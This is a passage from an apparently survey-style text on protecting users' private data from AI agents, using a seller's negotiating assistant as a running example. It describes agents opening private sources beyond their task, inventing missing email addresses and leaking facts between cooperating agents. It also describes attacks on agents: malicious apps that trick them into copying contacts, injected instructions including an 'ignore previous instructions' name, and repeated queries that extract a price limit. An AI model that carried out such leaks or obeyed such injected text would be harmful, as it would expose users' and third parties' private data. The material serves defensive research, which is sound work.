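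These methods aim to limit the sources an assistant can open (its reachable scope) to those it is meant to use (its authorised scope). This matters because agents do open private sources, even when they have no need to.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 55 tasks, each missing one personal fact. To book a ride from an airport, for example, the agent needs to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, look up the flight on a public page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three would give the same answer. Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs on average, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. Adding urgency to the request made no detectable difference.

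An instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source reduced how often the models opened the confidential source by only about 1 percentage point, from 30%. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was reduced the rate by 7 points. Using both reduced it by 15, which still left the models opening the confidential source in roughly one run in seven. Agents seem to need specific information about the sources before they will apply the general rule.

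In that experiment, a less intrusive source always had the answer. *GapLeak* examines what happens when no authorised source has it. A website's form asks for information the user hasn't supplied but the agent could find elsewhere. A person might leave the field blank or abandon the form, but an agent trained to finish its task may open other files and account pages, and everything it reads there enters its context. The website also offers optional fields, with notes suggesting that extra details would save time. The agent may fill these in with what it has read, including information about other people.

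The website can do this without hidden instructions. The travel form, for instance, includes a note that the name of a companion or assistant "may be useful" if the timing changes, which a business could write in good faith.

*GapLeak* tested four domains (job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms) with three agent frameworks and six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agent received a short summary of the user's information that lacked one required item, and could also open more sensitive sources. Average unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. This figure combines two scores from completed tasks, one for sensitive information about the user (36.2%) and one for information about other people (38.6%), so it is not the share of runs that leaked.

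The score for the user's own information averages the share of sensitive categories disclosed and the same share weighted by severity. The returns task has five categories, with weights of 2, 5, 2, 4 and 3. An agent that disclosed only billing details, which have a weight of 5, would score

½ × (1/5 + 5/16) ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Scores also differed widely between the frameworks in this average. DoBrowser, a commercial browser extension, scored between 66% and 79% in every domain except job applications. Agent-E scored much lower in most domains, but it completed only 10% to 20% of tasks, so it had few chances to disclose anything in a finished form.

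How far these agents exceeded their authority is debatable. Their instructions were to "start with" the summary, and included the address of the folder or account that held the rest. An agent that looked further did not disobey those instructions, and the word "unauthorised" reflects the researchers' definition of what the task required. But volunteering a relative's contact details in an optional field is hard to defend under any reading of the prompt.

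### When the missing item didn't lead to disclosure

*GapLeak* calls an item missing from the summary the main cause of disclosure. The clearest support comes from the returns task, where Claude Haiku 4.5's disclosure score was 0% when the summary was complete and 58.1% when an item was missing. On the medical form, the same change raised its score from 44.5% to 81.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, opened at least 74% of the sensitive pages in the shopping account whether or not anything was missing.

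In the job application, the summary left out the applicant's email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made one up in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but every application failed because the address was wrong. When the summary included the address, Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed every application and disclosed almost nothing. *GapLeak* suggests that an email address is easier to invent than an order number or insurance ID because its format is predictable. For an applicant, an invented address might be worse than a leak, because the employer's reply would go to a stranger or to nobody.

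In the travel booking, by contrast, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. When an item was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini 2.5 models left the optional fields blank. When everything was supplied, they finished the required fields easily, then followed the website's suggestions and added payment details and other people's contacts. *GapLeak* attributes this to the models no longer having to spend effort on the missing item, which is plausible but untested. Complete information therefore helps in most cases but isn't a reliable defence, especially since the website's operator decides what to ask for.

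### Written access rules

*GapLeak* also tested whether instructions could keep agents within the authorised scope. It used two versions, neither of which blocked access to anything. The mild version advised agents that the summary should normally be enough. The strict version listed what they could submit and told them not to rely on other files and to leave unavailable fields blank.

The table gives averages over all frameworks, models and domains. A task counts as compliant if the agent completed it without any unauthorised disclosure. The last column is the second divided by the first.

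| Condition | Tasks completed | Completed and compliant | Compliant share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website, full materials | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Manipulative website, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
| Manipulative website, item missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 25% |
| Same, with mild advice | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Same, with strict rules | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

The strict rules more than doubled compliant success, from 10.3% to 23.3%, but reduced overall task success. The size of that drop is unclear because *GapLeak* gives two starting figures. The first, 41.1%, is the average for all 64 combinations of framework, model and domain with an item missing, the same set that produced the 10.3%. From that baseline, task success fell by 11.3 percentage points. In its discussion of the rules, *GapLeak* instead gives a starting figure of 52.8%, which would make the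 drop 23 points, but doesn't explain what that figure covers. It may exclude the Agent-E framework, since leaving that out would raise the average to about 52.5%. The 41.1% is the better baseline because its coverage is clear.

If the last two columns cover the same runs, the rules helped more than *GapLeak* reports. The compliant share of completed tasks rose from about a quarter to more than three quarters. The paper's introduction states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under these rules, but its own averages imply about 22%.

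With BrowserUse, the framework that *GapLeak* studied most closely, the rules worked better in some tasks than in others. In the returns task, compliant success rose from 21.7% to 56.7%, because the private pages had nothing to do with the required fields. On the medical form, the strict rules stopped all disclosure, although agents still opened many of the sensitive sources. In the travel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and failed every time. In the job application, Sonnet's disclosure score was about 43% with or without the rules.

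The medical result shows that written rules can keep agents from entering information in a form, but the information was already in the agents' context, and they could have disclosed it in a later message. *GapLeak* proposes a check just before submission, which also leaves the agents with access to the sources.

### Apps that ask for data from other apps

A phone normally stops a shopping app from reading a banking app's data, but an agent that can operate both apps can carry the data across. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, built malicious apps that exploit this. In one example, a user asks the agent to check on a refund. The shopping app says it must first verify a contact, tells the agent to open the address book and copy a phone number, and withholds the refund status until it has the number.

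The agent can give the app data by reading it and typing it in, sending it with the phone's share function, or granting the app permission to read it directly. A permission may expose the whole address book and can outlast the task. Across nine agents, five models and three phone systems, the apps obtained the data in 13,835 of 14,650 trials (94.4%). Even when the agent could skip the request and still finish the task, about half of the previously successful attacks worked again.

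Wu and colleagues then tested defences with one agent and all five models. The table gives the share of trials in which the app still obtained the data.

| Defence | Typed in by the agent | Sent by sharing | Through a permission | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| General instruction on least privilege | 91.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| User's explicit prohibition | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% | 50.1% |
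| Check that actions fit the task | 94.6% | 93.3% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
| Check of permitted data flows | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

The general instruction to use only the personal data necessary for the task made almost no difference, but the explicit prohibition on granting permissions or taking personal data from other apps nearly halved the attacks. This is probably because a malicious app can make almost any disclosure look necessary, while opening the address book is harder to reconcile with an order not to take data from other apps. *PrivacySkills* reports a similar result, in which the general instruction also did little until the agents had labels showing which sources were intrusive.

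### Instructions and enforced limits

*GapLeak* describes least privilege as necessary but not sufficient. Its experiments support a narrower conclusion, that written instructions about which sources to use don't reliably keep an agent out of the others. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns the access a program actually has, and an agent that can open the user's entire order history has that access regardless of its instructions. The experiments didn't test what happens when the agent can't open the other sources.

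An enforced limit would stop the agent from fetching the missing item or picking up other private facts along the way. The agent could still leave the field blank, ask the user or invent an answer, and the job applications suggest that some models would invent one. An enforced limit therefore needs a working way for the agent to ask the user questions, and a rule against making up missing values.

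The evidence on enforcement is limited, and some of it is discouraging. Wu and colleagues tested a setting that lets apps block screenshots, using GPT-5.6 Luna and all nine agents. On HarmonyOS, Huawei's phone system, it cut successful attacks from 39 out of 40 to none. On Android it stopped just over half of them, and on iPhones it had no effect, because agents could still get the same content by other means. The setting also prevents agents from doing legitimate tasks that need the hidden data. Nearly two thirds of the attacks got past the check of permitted data flows, which was meant to block improper transfers.

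An enforced limit has to cover every route to the data, including screenshots, files, the share function and the agent's power to grant new permissions. It also has to be based on the task as the user defined it. If a check relies on a shopping app's claim that a refund requires a phone number, it will approve sending the number, however strictly it enforces its rules.

Instructions are still useful because the assistant needs access to some private facts. Once Ana has agreed a sale, her assistant needs her address, and only its judgement or a later check can keep it from telling the wrong person. The sale never requires the date of her move or the medical reason for it, so she can keep those in an account the assistant can't open. If a buyer asks for them or a form has a field for them, the assistant can tell her they were requested.

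## Compartmentalization: separating contexts, memories and agents

The assistant needs some facts at some point during the sale, such as Ana's address and her limit of 320 euros. Compartmentalization keeps each of these facts in one part of the system, which may be a separate session, memory or program, and controls what passes from there to the part that writes to the buyer. The assistant as a whole can then use the fact without including it in the context of the model that talks to the buyer.

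### A fresh session for each counterparty

The simplest way to separate information is to start a new session for every buyer. If three people ask about the bicycle, each conversation gets its own context, containing the listing and that buyer's messages. Nothing one buyer writes, such as a phone number, a best offer or a hidden instruction, can then reach another buyer's conversation. Once Ana has agreed a price, the collection can be arranged in a new session whose context includes her address but not the haggling.

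This works only if a new session starts empty, and many assistants now carry memories from one session to the next. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and worked the details into ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. They deleted the chats but left the saved memory in place. Claude had kept 31.3% of the details and ChatGPT 80.7%.

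All five assistants have memory switched on by default, and their memory controls were unreliable. When asked directly about single details, the assistants revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of them than their memory pages displayed. After Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the saved memory and waited 48 hours, every assistant still disclosed something, at average rates from 2.1% of answers for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. Ana would do better to switch memory off before dealing with buyers than to rely on deleting it afterwards.

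Remembered facts can also reach outsiders. Gemini was the only one of the five that sent emails by itself in these tests. In 31.9% of attempts, its email included a remembered detail that nobody had mentioned in that session, and 59 of the 83 details, including a home address, leaked at least once. The prompts were meant to draw these details out, so the 31.9% figure doesn't represent everyday use.

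Assistants that run on the user's own computer can have even less separation. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and two related systems in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. In this design, the user's request, the files the agent reads and the instructions of any add-ons all share one context, and outgoing calls share one set of credentials. OpenClaw does let users restrict a sub-agent's tools and set permissions by file path. SeClaw, a security-focused variant, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features.

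### Memory divided by purpose

An assistant with no memory has to ask Ana for the same facts every time. One compromise is to keep separate memories for selling, health, work and so on, and open only the one the task requires.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens without such divisions. Its ten invented users had an average of 147 remembered facts each. The model had all of a user's facts in its context while it wrote messages for about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed in at least one task where it should have withheld them. As in *AgentCIScope*, the rate covers only clear cases, on which strict, pragmatic and relaxed judgements of privacy agreed.

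GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times, because the model leaked different facts in response to the same prompt. The rate can only rise with use, since each fact the model reveals stays in the count. This is reasonable, because a user can't take a disclosure back, but it doesn't mean that any single recipient learned a quarter of the user's facts. With five runs per task, the eight models' rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o, which conveyed only 44% of the facts its recipients needed, to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

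Mireshghallah and colleagues also kept the number of useful facts constant while adding unsuitable ones. With more unsuitable facts, GPT-5 committed more violations, and its messages became no more complete. For these tasks, leaving the unsuitable facts out of the context would have improved privacy without making the messages less complete.

Dividing memory by subject would have stopped the message that told emergency-room staff about a withheld bonus of 3,500 dollars, and probably the one that told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. It would do less to prevent the sharing of unnecessary details within the relevant subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it conveyed 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but its violation rate for other financial facts was 14.3%. A finance memory would contain both kinds of facts, so the assistant would still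 have to choose which ones to share.

It also matters whether the division limits what the model reads. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues reorganise the same memories by subject or into a two-level tree, without changing the model. Headings may help a model group related facts, but they don't remove any facts from what it reads. Ana's medical reason is safe from the buyer only if the software never loads the health memory during the sale.

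Compartments can also separate a fact from the context needed to understand it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives an example from the CIMemories data: one memory introduces a user called Troy Salzar, and later ones refer to him only as "he". If the later memories are stored in another compartment, the model can't identify him, so each stored fact has to make sense by itself.

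### A private component that answers narrow questions

Ana's limit calls for stricter separation because the assistant needs it while talking to the buyer. AirGapAgent's two-model design keeps unneeded facts from the model in the conversation, but still gives it the facts the task needs, including the limit. A small program can instead store the limit, 320, and keep it from the model that writes to the buyer. The program receives an offer and returns "accept" if the offer is at least 320 and "refuse" if it is lower.

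But each answer reveals something about the limit, and the buyer can combine the answers. Suppose he believes the limit is a whole number between 300 and 400 euros, and can ask "Would she take this much?" without committing himself. He asks about the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Price he asks about | Answer | Where the limit must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Accept | 300 to 350 |
| 325 | Accept | 300 to 325 |
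| 312 | Refuse | 313 to 325 |
| 319 | Refuse | 320 to 325 |
| 322 | Accept | 320 to 322 |
| 321 | Accept | 320 or 321 |
| 320 | Accept | 320 |

Seven answers are always enough. There are 101 possible limits, each answer can halve the number that remain, and

2⁶ = 64 < 101 ≤ 128 = 2⁷.

Starting from a wider range would hardly slow him down, because doubling the range adds only one question.

A cap on the number of questions gives only limited protection, because the first few answers reveal the most. After three, the buyer has narrowed 101 possibilities to 13. Making every question a firm offer works better. If he asks about 350 and the program accepts, he has bought the bicycle for 350. He can still start low and raise his offer in small steps, so Ana needs a cap as well. With three firm offers, small steps such as 305, 310 and 315 would all fail, and with larger steps he risks paying more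 than necessary.

The cap should apply to the whole sale, not to each account, because otherwise seven friends could ask one question each. The program should also take offers directly from the selling site's offer form. If the outward-facing model could query the program freely, an injected instruction might make the model ask all seven questions and report the result.

### What passes between cooperating agents

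A yes-or-no program can't handle every private fact. To arrange a collection time, for example, Ana might use a second language model that reads her calendar and passes suggestions to the one writing to the buyer. Messages between the two models can then contain private facts.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive facts, of which the task needed three. Five models, all from 2024, did each task once as a single agent and once as a pair, in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. The table shows, for each place, the share of runs in which at least one unnecessary sensitive fact appeared there.

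| Where the fact appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work made the final output reveal less private information but spread private facts more widely inside the system. Checking only the final output would miss violations in 41.7% of all runs, or about 61% of the runs with a leak somewhere (41.7 / 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues report the 41.7% as a share of violations, but it is a share of all runs.

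A leak between Ana's agents is less serious than a leak to a buyer, because the information hasn't yet reached an outsider. Such a leak matters most when the receiving agent is the one that talks to the buyer, because the separation has failed.

The usual level of internal leakage is also uncertain. In a smaller test without attacks, covering four common agent frameworks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main test to its attacks, but that rate was 69.3% even in the main test's attack-free scenarios.

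Telling the agents to protect privacy made little difference to their internal messages. In one comparison, such an instruction reduced leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but leaks in the internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter that masked every fact the receiving channel wasn't supposed to carry cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in a test of 120 scenarios. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed what the filter removed. For Ana's calendar, a fixed format would avoid much of this problem, because a calendar agent that can send only a date and a time has no field for mentioning the removal van.

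### Labels that follow the data

Her address needs different handling because the buyer eventually has to receive it in full. Information-flow control handles this by attaching a label to each piece of data and checking the label whenever the data is about to leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a gate, which determines once whether an agent may use a resource. Labels still restrict the data after the agent has read it.

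In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a label can list the people who may read something. If the model writes a text z using sources x and y, only people who may read both sources may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The software then permits a message only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. Suppose the assistant has read the listing, which anyone may read, and an email about Ana's knee, which only Ana and her doctor may read. Only Ana and her doctor may read anything the assistant writes next, so the software blocks it from being sent to the buyer.

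The rule also blocks harmless messages. After the assistant has read the email about her knee, the software would block even "The brakes are fine", because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the sentence. How finely to label the parts of a model's context remains an open problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping restricted or untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, as Girrens and Wang (2026) describe it in *SPA*, one model turns the user's request into a short program. A second, isolated model reads untrusted material such as emails, but can't change that program. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. The protection therefore depends on every policy being correct.

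FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, stores sensitive or untrusted results in named variables. The planning model sees only the names, so it can instruct the software to send the contents of "address" to the buyer without reading the address. Before sending it, the software checks whether the buyer is a permitted reader. Ana could add him as one after they agree on a price, and the software would reject the request until then.

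FIDES is better suited to bargaining than CaMeL. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what its tools return, whereas a seller's next move depends on the buyer's last message. The FIDES planner can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards, or ask an isolated model a limited question about its contents, such as whether a message contains an offer.

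Labels can also protect stored information. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, saves each result with its label and shows later planning sessions only a description of the result. If Ana's assistant stored her account number this way after one sale, the same restrictions would apply to it in the next sale.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced measure. It is the only mechanism in their survey that addresses both inferences across sessions and leaks from combining separate pieces of data. But Costa and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee, which covers data the agent passes on directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or how long they take. So the buyer could still work out Ana's limit from a series of acceptances and refusals.

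FIDES gives yes-or-no answers a special label because they carry little information, and a policy can allow them where it would block free text. But under FIDES's rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still count as yes-or-no. The labels alone wouldn't show that seven answers had revealed the limit, so the program that holds the limit also needs to count the answers.

Another exception is risky in a negotiation. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a looser policy that lets an agent send data to someone outside the list of readers if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. A negotiating assistant rarely meets that condition because it has usually just read a message from the counterparty.

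### An assistant for two rival clients

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (David Brewer and Michael Nash, 1989) formalized how financial and consulting firms keep clients' secrets apart. Under its rule, what a consultant may read depends on what they have already read. Companies are sorted into groups of competitors. A consultant may start with any company, but after opening its confidential files may not open those of another company in the same group. Someone who has read a bank's files can still read an oil company's, but not another bank's.

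Suppose a freight broker uses an AI assistant to negotiate shipping rates for two rival bicycle makers, Northwheel and Vela. Once a session has opened Northwheel's file, the Brewer-Nash rule bars it from opening Vela's. A human negotiator can't forget what Northwheel pays, so the broker would need a second person for Vela. With an AI assistant, the broker can instead start a second session that has never had access to Northwheel's data. The rule should therefore apply to each session and its memory, rather than to the assistant as a product.

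A second rule covers indirect routes. Suppose Northwheel's session also works for a steel mill, which competes with neither client. It could copy Northwheel's rates into the mill's file, where Vela's session might later read them. Brewer and Nash prevent this by barring anyone who can read two companies' confidential data from writing to either company's files. With an AI assistant, the rates could also leak through a shared memory, a log or a note on negotiating tactics. Training the model on both clients' conversations would create another route.

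Brewer and Nash exempt data that no longer reveals which company it came from, such as an industry average. With two clients, averaging offers no protection. If Northwheel pays 2,300 euros per container and learns that the average is 2,200, it can calculate that Vela pays 2,100.

Reader labels give a similar result. If Northwheel and the broker may read one file, and Vela and the broker may read the other, then only the broker may read anything derived from both:

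{Northwheel, broker} ∩ {Vela, broker} = {broker}.

A label system would let one session open both files and then block its messages to the clients, whereas the Brewer-Nash rule stops the session from opening the second file. The rule is safer for negotiations, because a model that has read Vela's rate could use it to adjust how hard it bargains for Northwheel without ever writing the rate down.

### Failed tasks, delays and repeated questions

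Separation can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging apps, where some of the data can contain injected instructions. Against a basic agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded with the label checks on. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents, using GPT-4o, completed when nobody was attacking them.

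| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent in three of the four areas, but still far fewer than an agent without checks. The loss was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, which completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES. In SPA, turning on the label checks lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. The main reason is that many ordinary tasks, such as paying the amount on an invoice, require acting on outside information, which an assistant that negotiates does constantly.

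Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of the checks, because the checked agent has to finish without help, while the unchecked one would need a person to approve each important action in careful real use. They count those approvals instead. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source once. If a trusted email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each action.

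The extra steps also take time. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a basic agent reads three emails and creates a calendar event in two steps. FIDES needs five, because an isolated model first checks whether there is a meeting request and later extracts the details. A buyer would hardly notice a few more seconds but might notice an hour's wait for Ana to answer her assistant's question.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately designed Prudentia so that users can't permanently remove the restrictions on a private fact, because whether it is appropriate to release the fact depends on the situation. Under that design, Ana's assistant would ask her each time before it gave a buyer her address, which is what Robb had expected Muse to do.

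## Redaction and abstraction: changing data before it is seen

Compartments and labels control where a fact can go, but they don't make it less detailed. Once Ana agrees to release her calendar, the buyer could learn about her physiotherapy as well as her free evenings. Redaction removes or masks such details, and abstraction replaces them with a less specific statement that still serves the task.

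Software can redact or abstract data before the assistant reads it or before the counterparty receives it. Doing so before the assistant reads the data keeps the original out of the context, so the counterparty cannot question the assistant into revealing it. Doing so later leaves the original in the context, but the software can then base the change on who will receive the information and why.

Developers built many redaction tools to hide data from the company that runs the model. These tools usually put the original details back into the model's answer. This is harmless when the answer goes to Ana, but it would disclose the details if the answer went to a buyer.

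### Four ways to change a detail

Suppose Ana's calendar for Tuesday says "16:30–17:45, physiotherapy for knee, Dr Sauer". Deleting the entry hides her treatment, but the assistant may then offer the buyer 17:00, when she is out. Masking the words keeps the time blocked, but readers can tell that something is hidden. A consistent placeholder replaces Dr Sauer's name with PERSON_1 wherever it appears, so the assistant can tell that two appointments are with the same person. Generalisation reduces the whole day to "free after 18:00 on Tuesday", which is true and is all the buyer needs.

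Ana's sale calls for a mixture of these methods.

| Fact | What the assistant reads | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | "Free after 18:00 on Tuesday" | The same |
| Home address | The district, and a placeholder for the full address | The district, then the full address after the sale is agreed |
| Bank details | A placeholder for a payment link | The payment link |

The buyer never needs the account number, because the link takes him to a payment service that passes the money on. The service's page may show Ana's name, however. The address placeholder lets the assistant write the collection message without reading the address.

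### Placeholders that trusted code fills in

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes how such placeholders can work. Software on the user's computer replaces each private value with a label before any text goes to the model, and keeps a table matching the two. When the model's output includes a request to use a label, the software restores the value only if the label is in the table, has the expected type and stays within the allowed scope.

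The form of the labels that replace private text strongly affects whether an agent can finish its task. On 200 artificial computer tasks, four models completed between 93.5% and 100% with the original text. Generic labels cut this to 2.5% for every model, while SlotGuard's labels kept it between 89.5% and 100%. SlotGuard preserves the parts of a value that an agent needs, so a file named after an employee's layoff still appears as a PDF in the legal folder. These tasks depended heavily on file paths, so generic labels would probably do less harm in a bicycle sale.

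The model may also damage a placeholder while writing. According to *PromptGraph* (2026), its restoring code checks each placeholder against a private table and leaves altered or invented ones unchanged. If Ana's assistant misspelled its address placeholder, the buyer would see the misspelled placeholder instead of her address. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested restoration with a tool he had built. It restored at least 99% of placeholders in English documents but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, mainly because it put surnames into the wrong grammatical form.

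Some tools use realistic substitutes instead of visible labels. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts a date by a secret number of days and reverses the shift in the model's answer. If the substitute date is ṽ, the shift is Δ and the calendar has N days, the original is

v = (ṽ − Δ) mod N.

A date that the model works out from the substitute, such as one three days earlier, is therefore correct once the software converts it back. But if the software fails to restore a date in a message to the buyer, he may turn up on the wrong day, whereas a leftover placeholder would be an obvious mistake.

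Restoring the value in a message to an outside party discloses it. Ana's software must therefore also check that this buyer is now allowed to have the address, as FIDES does with its named variables. Otherwise he could get it by persuading the model to write the placeholder too early.

### The two firewalls

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* generalises the user's data before the assistant reads it and converts the counterparty's messages into a fixed set of fields. A language model writes the rules for both steps in advance, separately for travel, insurance and real estate.

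Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the generalisation rules by comparing normal conversations with ones in which a company's agent tried to extract private facts or manipulate the assistant. The contrast helps separate the details a task needs from those that only an attacker requests. For travel, the rules turn exact ages into "adult" or "child" and block passport details, but they let dietary restrictions through because a restaurant needs them. The model wrote the list of permitted message fields from the normal conversations alone, because attacks might have added fields that no honest company needs, such as a full medical history.

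When the assistant requests some of the user's data, a separate language model rewrites it first. Like AirGapAgent's minimiser, this model never receives the counterparty's messages. In one example, a street address in Paris becomes "Departing from Paris area", and medical check-ups on two days in June become dates when the traveller is unavailable.

Another model translates each incoming message into fields such as a price or a date. Ordinary code then deletes any field that isn't on a list of allowed fields and any value of the wrong type. The code also replaces names with labels, so even a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant only as "hotel_3". With a similar list for bicycle sales, if a buyer offered 330 euros and asked why Ana was selling, the assistant would see only the offer.

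The system's designers tested it on the benchmark by Gomaa and colleagues, in which company agents use pretexts to obtain private facts. The table gives GPT-5's results for travel planning. Coverage is the share of a trip's required parts, such as transport and accommodation, that the finished plan included.

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% |
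| Generalised data only | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| Converted messages only | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% |

Generalising the data prevented about two thirds of the leaks, but converting the messages prevented slightly more. Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping the counterparty's questions and pretexts from reaching the assistant. With both firewalls, attack success rates for all four models tested fell to between 7.3% and 9.2%.

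With this protection, GPT-5's average coverage in the privacy tests across all three domains fell from 96.6% to 91.5%, although a judge model rated its plans slightly higher. The paper reports no loss of usefulness, which isn't quite true of GPT-5.

Most of the remaining leaks gave the right kind of information in too much detail. For instance, an assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Others came from free text in a permitted field, such as the recent claims in an insurance record, which listed specific equipment and amounts. Ana's notes on the condition of her bicycle could cause the same problem if they said "hardly ridden since my operation".

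The rules also worked for invented users whose conversations weren't used to write them. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 9.1% of the time for those users, compared with 6.4% for the others. But both groups faced the same kinds of attack, so a counterparty with a new approach might succeed more often.

### Hiding parts of a screen

An agent that works through websites reads whole pages, including notifications and menus that have nothing to do with its task. *Minim* gives every element of a page two scores from 0 to 10, one for sensitivity (s) and one for how necessary it is to the task (n). A fixed rule then decides what happens to it:

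- if n < 1, remove the element
- if n ≥ 1 and s ≥ 5, keep the element but mask its sensitive content
- if n ≥ 1 and s < 5, keep it unchanged

If a login code appears in a notification while the agent is replying to an email, the rule removes the code because it is sensitive and the task doesn't need it. An address field in a checkout form is also sensitive, but the task needs it, so the agent still gets the field with the address masked.

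The designers also tried removing these necessary but sensitive elements or showing them in full. Leakage here is the amount of sensitive content shared that the task didn't need, relative to sending the whole page.

| Treatment of necessary, sensitive elements | Necessary elements kept | Necessary buttons and fields kept | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 94.9% | 99.3% | 0.1010 |
| Removed | 90.5% | 96.5% | 0.0989 |
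| Shown in full | 94.9% | 99.3% | 0.1014 |

The test shows that removing the elements took away some of the fields an agent needs to finish its task, but it doesn't show how much privacy masking them adds. Showing them in full barely raised the measured leakage, because the measure counts only content the task doesn't need, while the rule masks content it classifies as necessary.

*Minim* is designed to hide data from the server that runs the model. It would protect Ana's data from a buyer only to the extent that the model can't repeat what the software removed.

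### Rewriting requests to outside tools

An assistant also discloses information when it uses a tool run by another company, such as a weather service or a map. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) changes the request after the model writes it and before the tool receives it. Such software could run as an interceptor in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Kochar and colleagues point out that these interceptors can filter or modify what passes through.

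In Li and Xu's main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent's request to the weather service contains the hospital's name and street address. ToolMinimize finds the sensitive items, uses the tool's specification to work out what the service needs, and changes the location to "New York, NY". It can also delete an optional field, insert a harmless substitute or shorten a precise value such as a map coordinate.

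Li and Xu score each request by adding up, for every sensitive item it contains,

sensitivity × exposure × necessity,

where the last factor is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. Exposure is 1 for an outside company without a data contract. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each, so the original request scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and the rewritten one scores 0.

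ToolMinimize reduced this score by 81.2% to 92.0% on 307 requests from three models. But the measure has a serious gap for an assistant that writes to people. An email needs a body, so the basic version treats everything in the body as necessary and scores it 0. When Li and Xu asked three models to email a manager about a day off, all three mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks, which the basic version would leave in.

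An optional extension asks GPT-4o whether the task needs each sensitive item, and removes those it doesn't need from the text. By Li and Xu's measure, this removed all the unnecessary items detected in their test emails and messages. It added about 0.8 seconds to each request, which hardly matters in a bicycle sale. But the protection then depends on a language model's judgement of what is necessary, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were poor at judging this.

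### Why removing names is not enough

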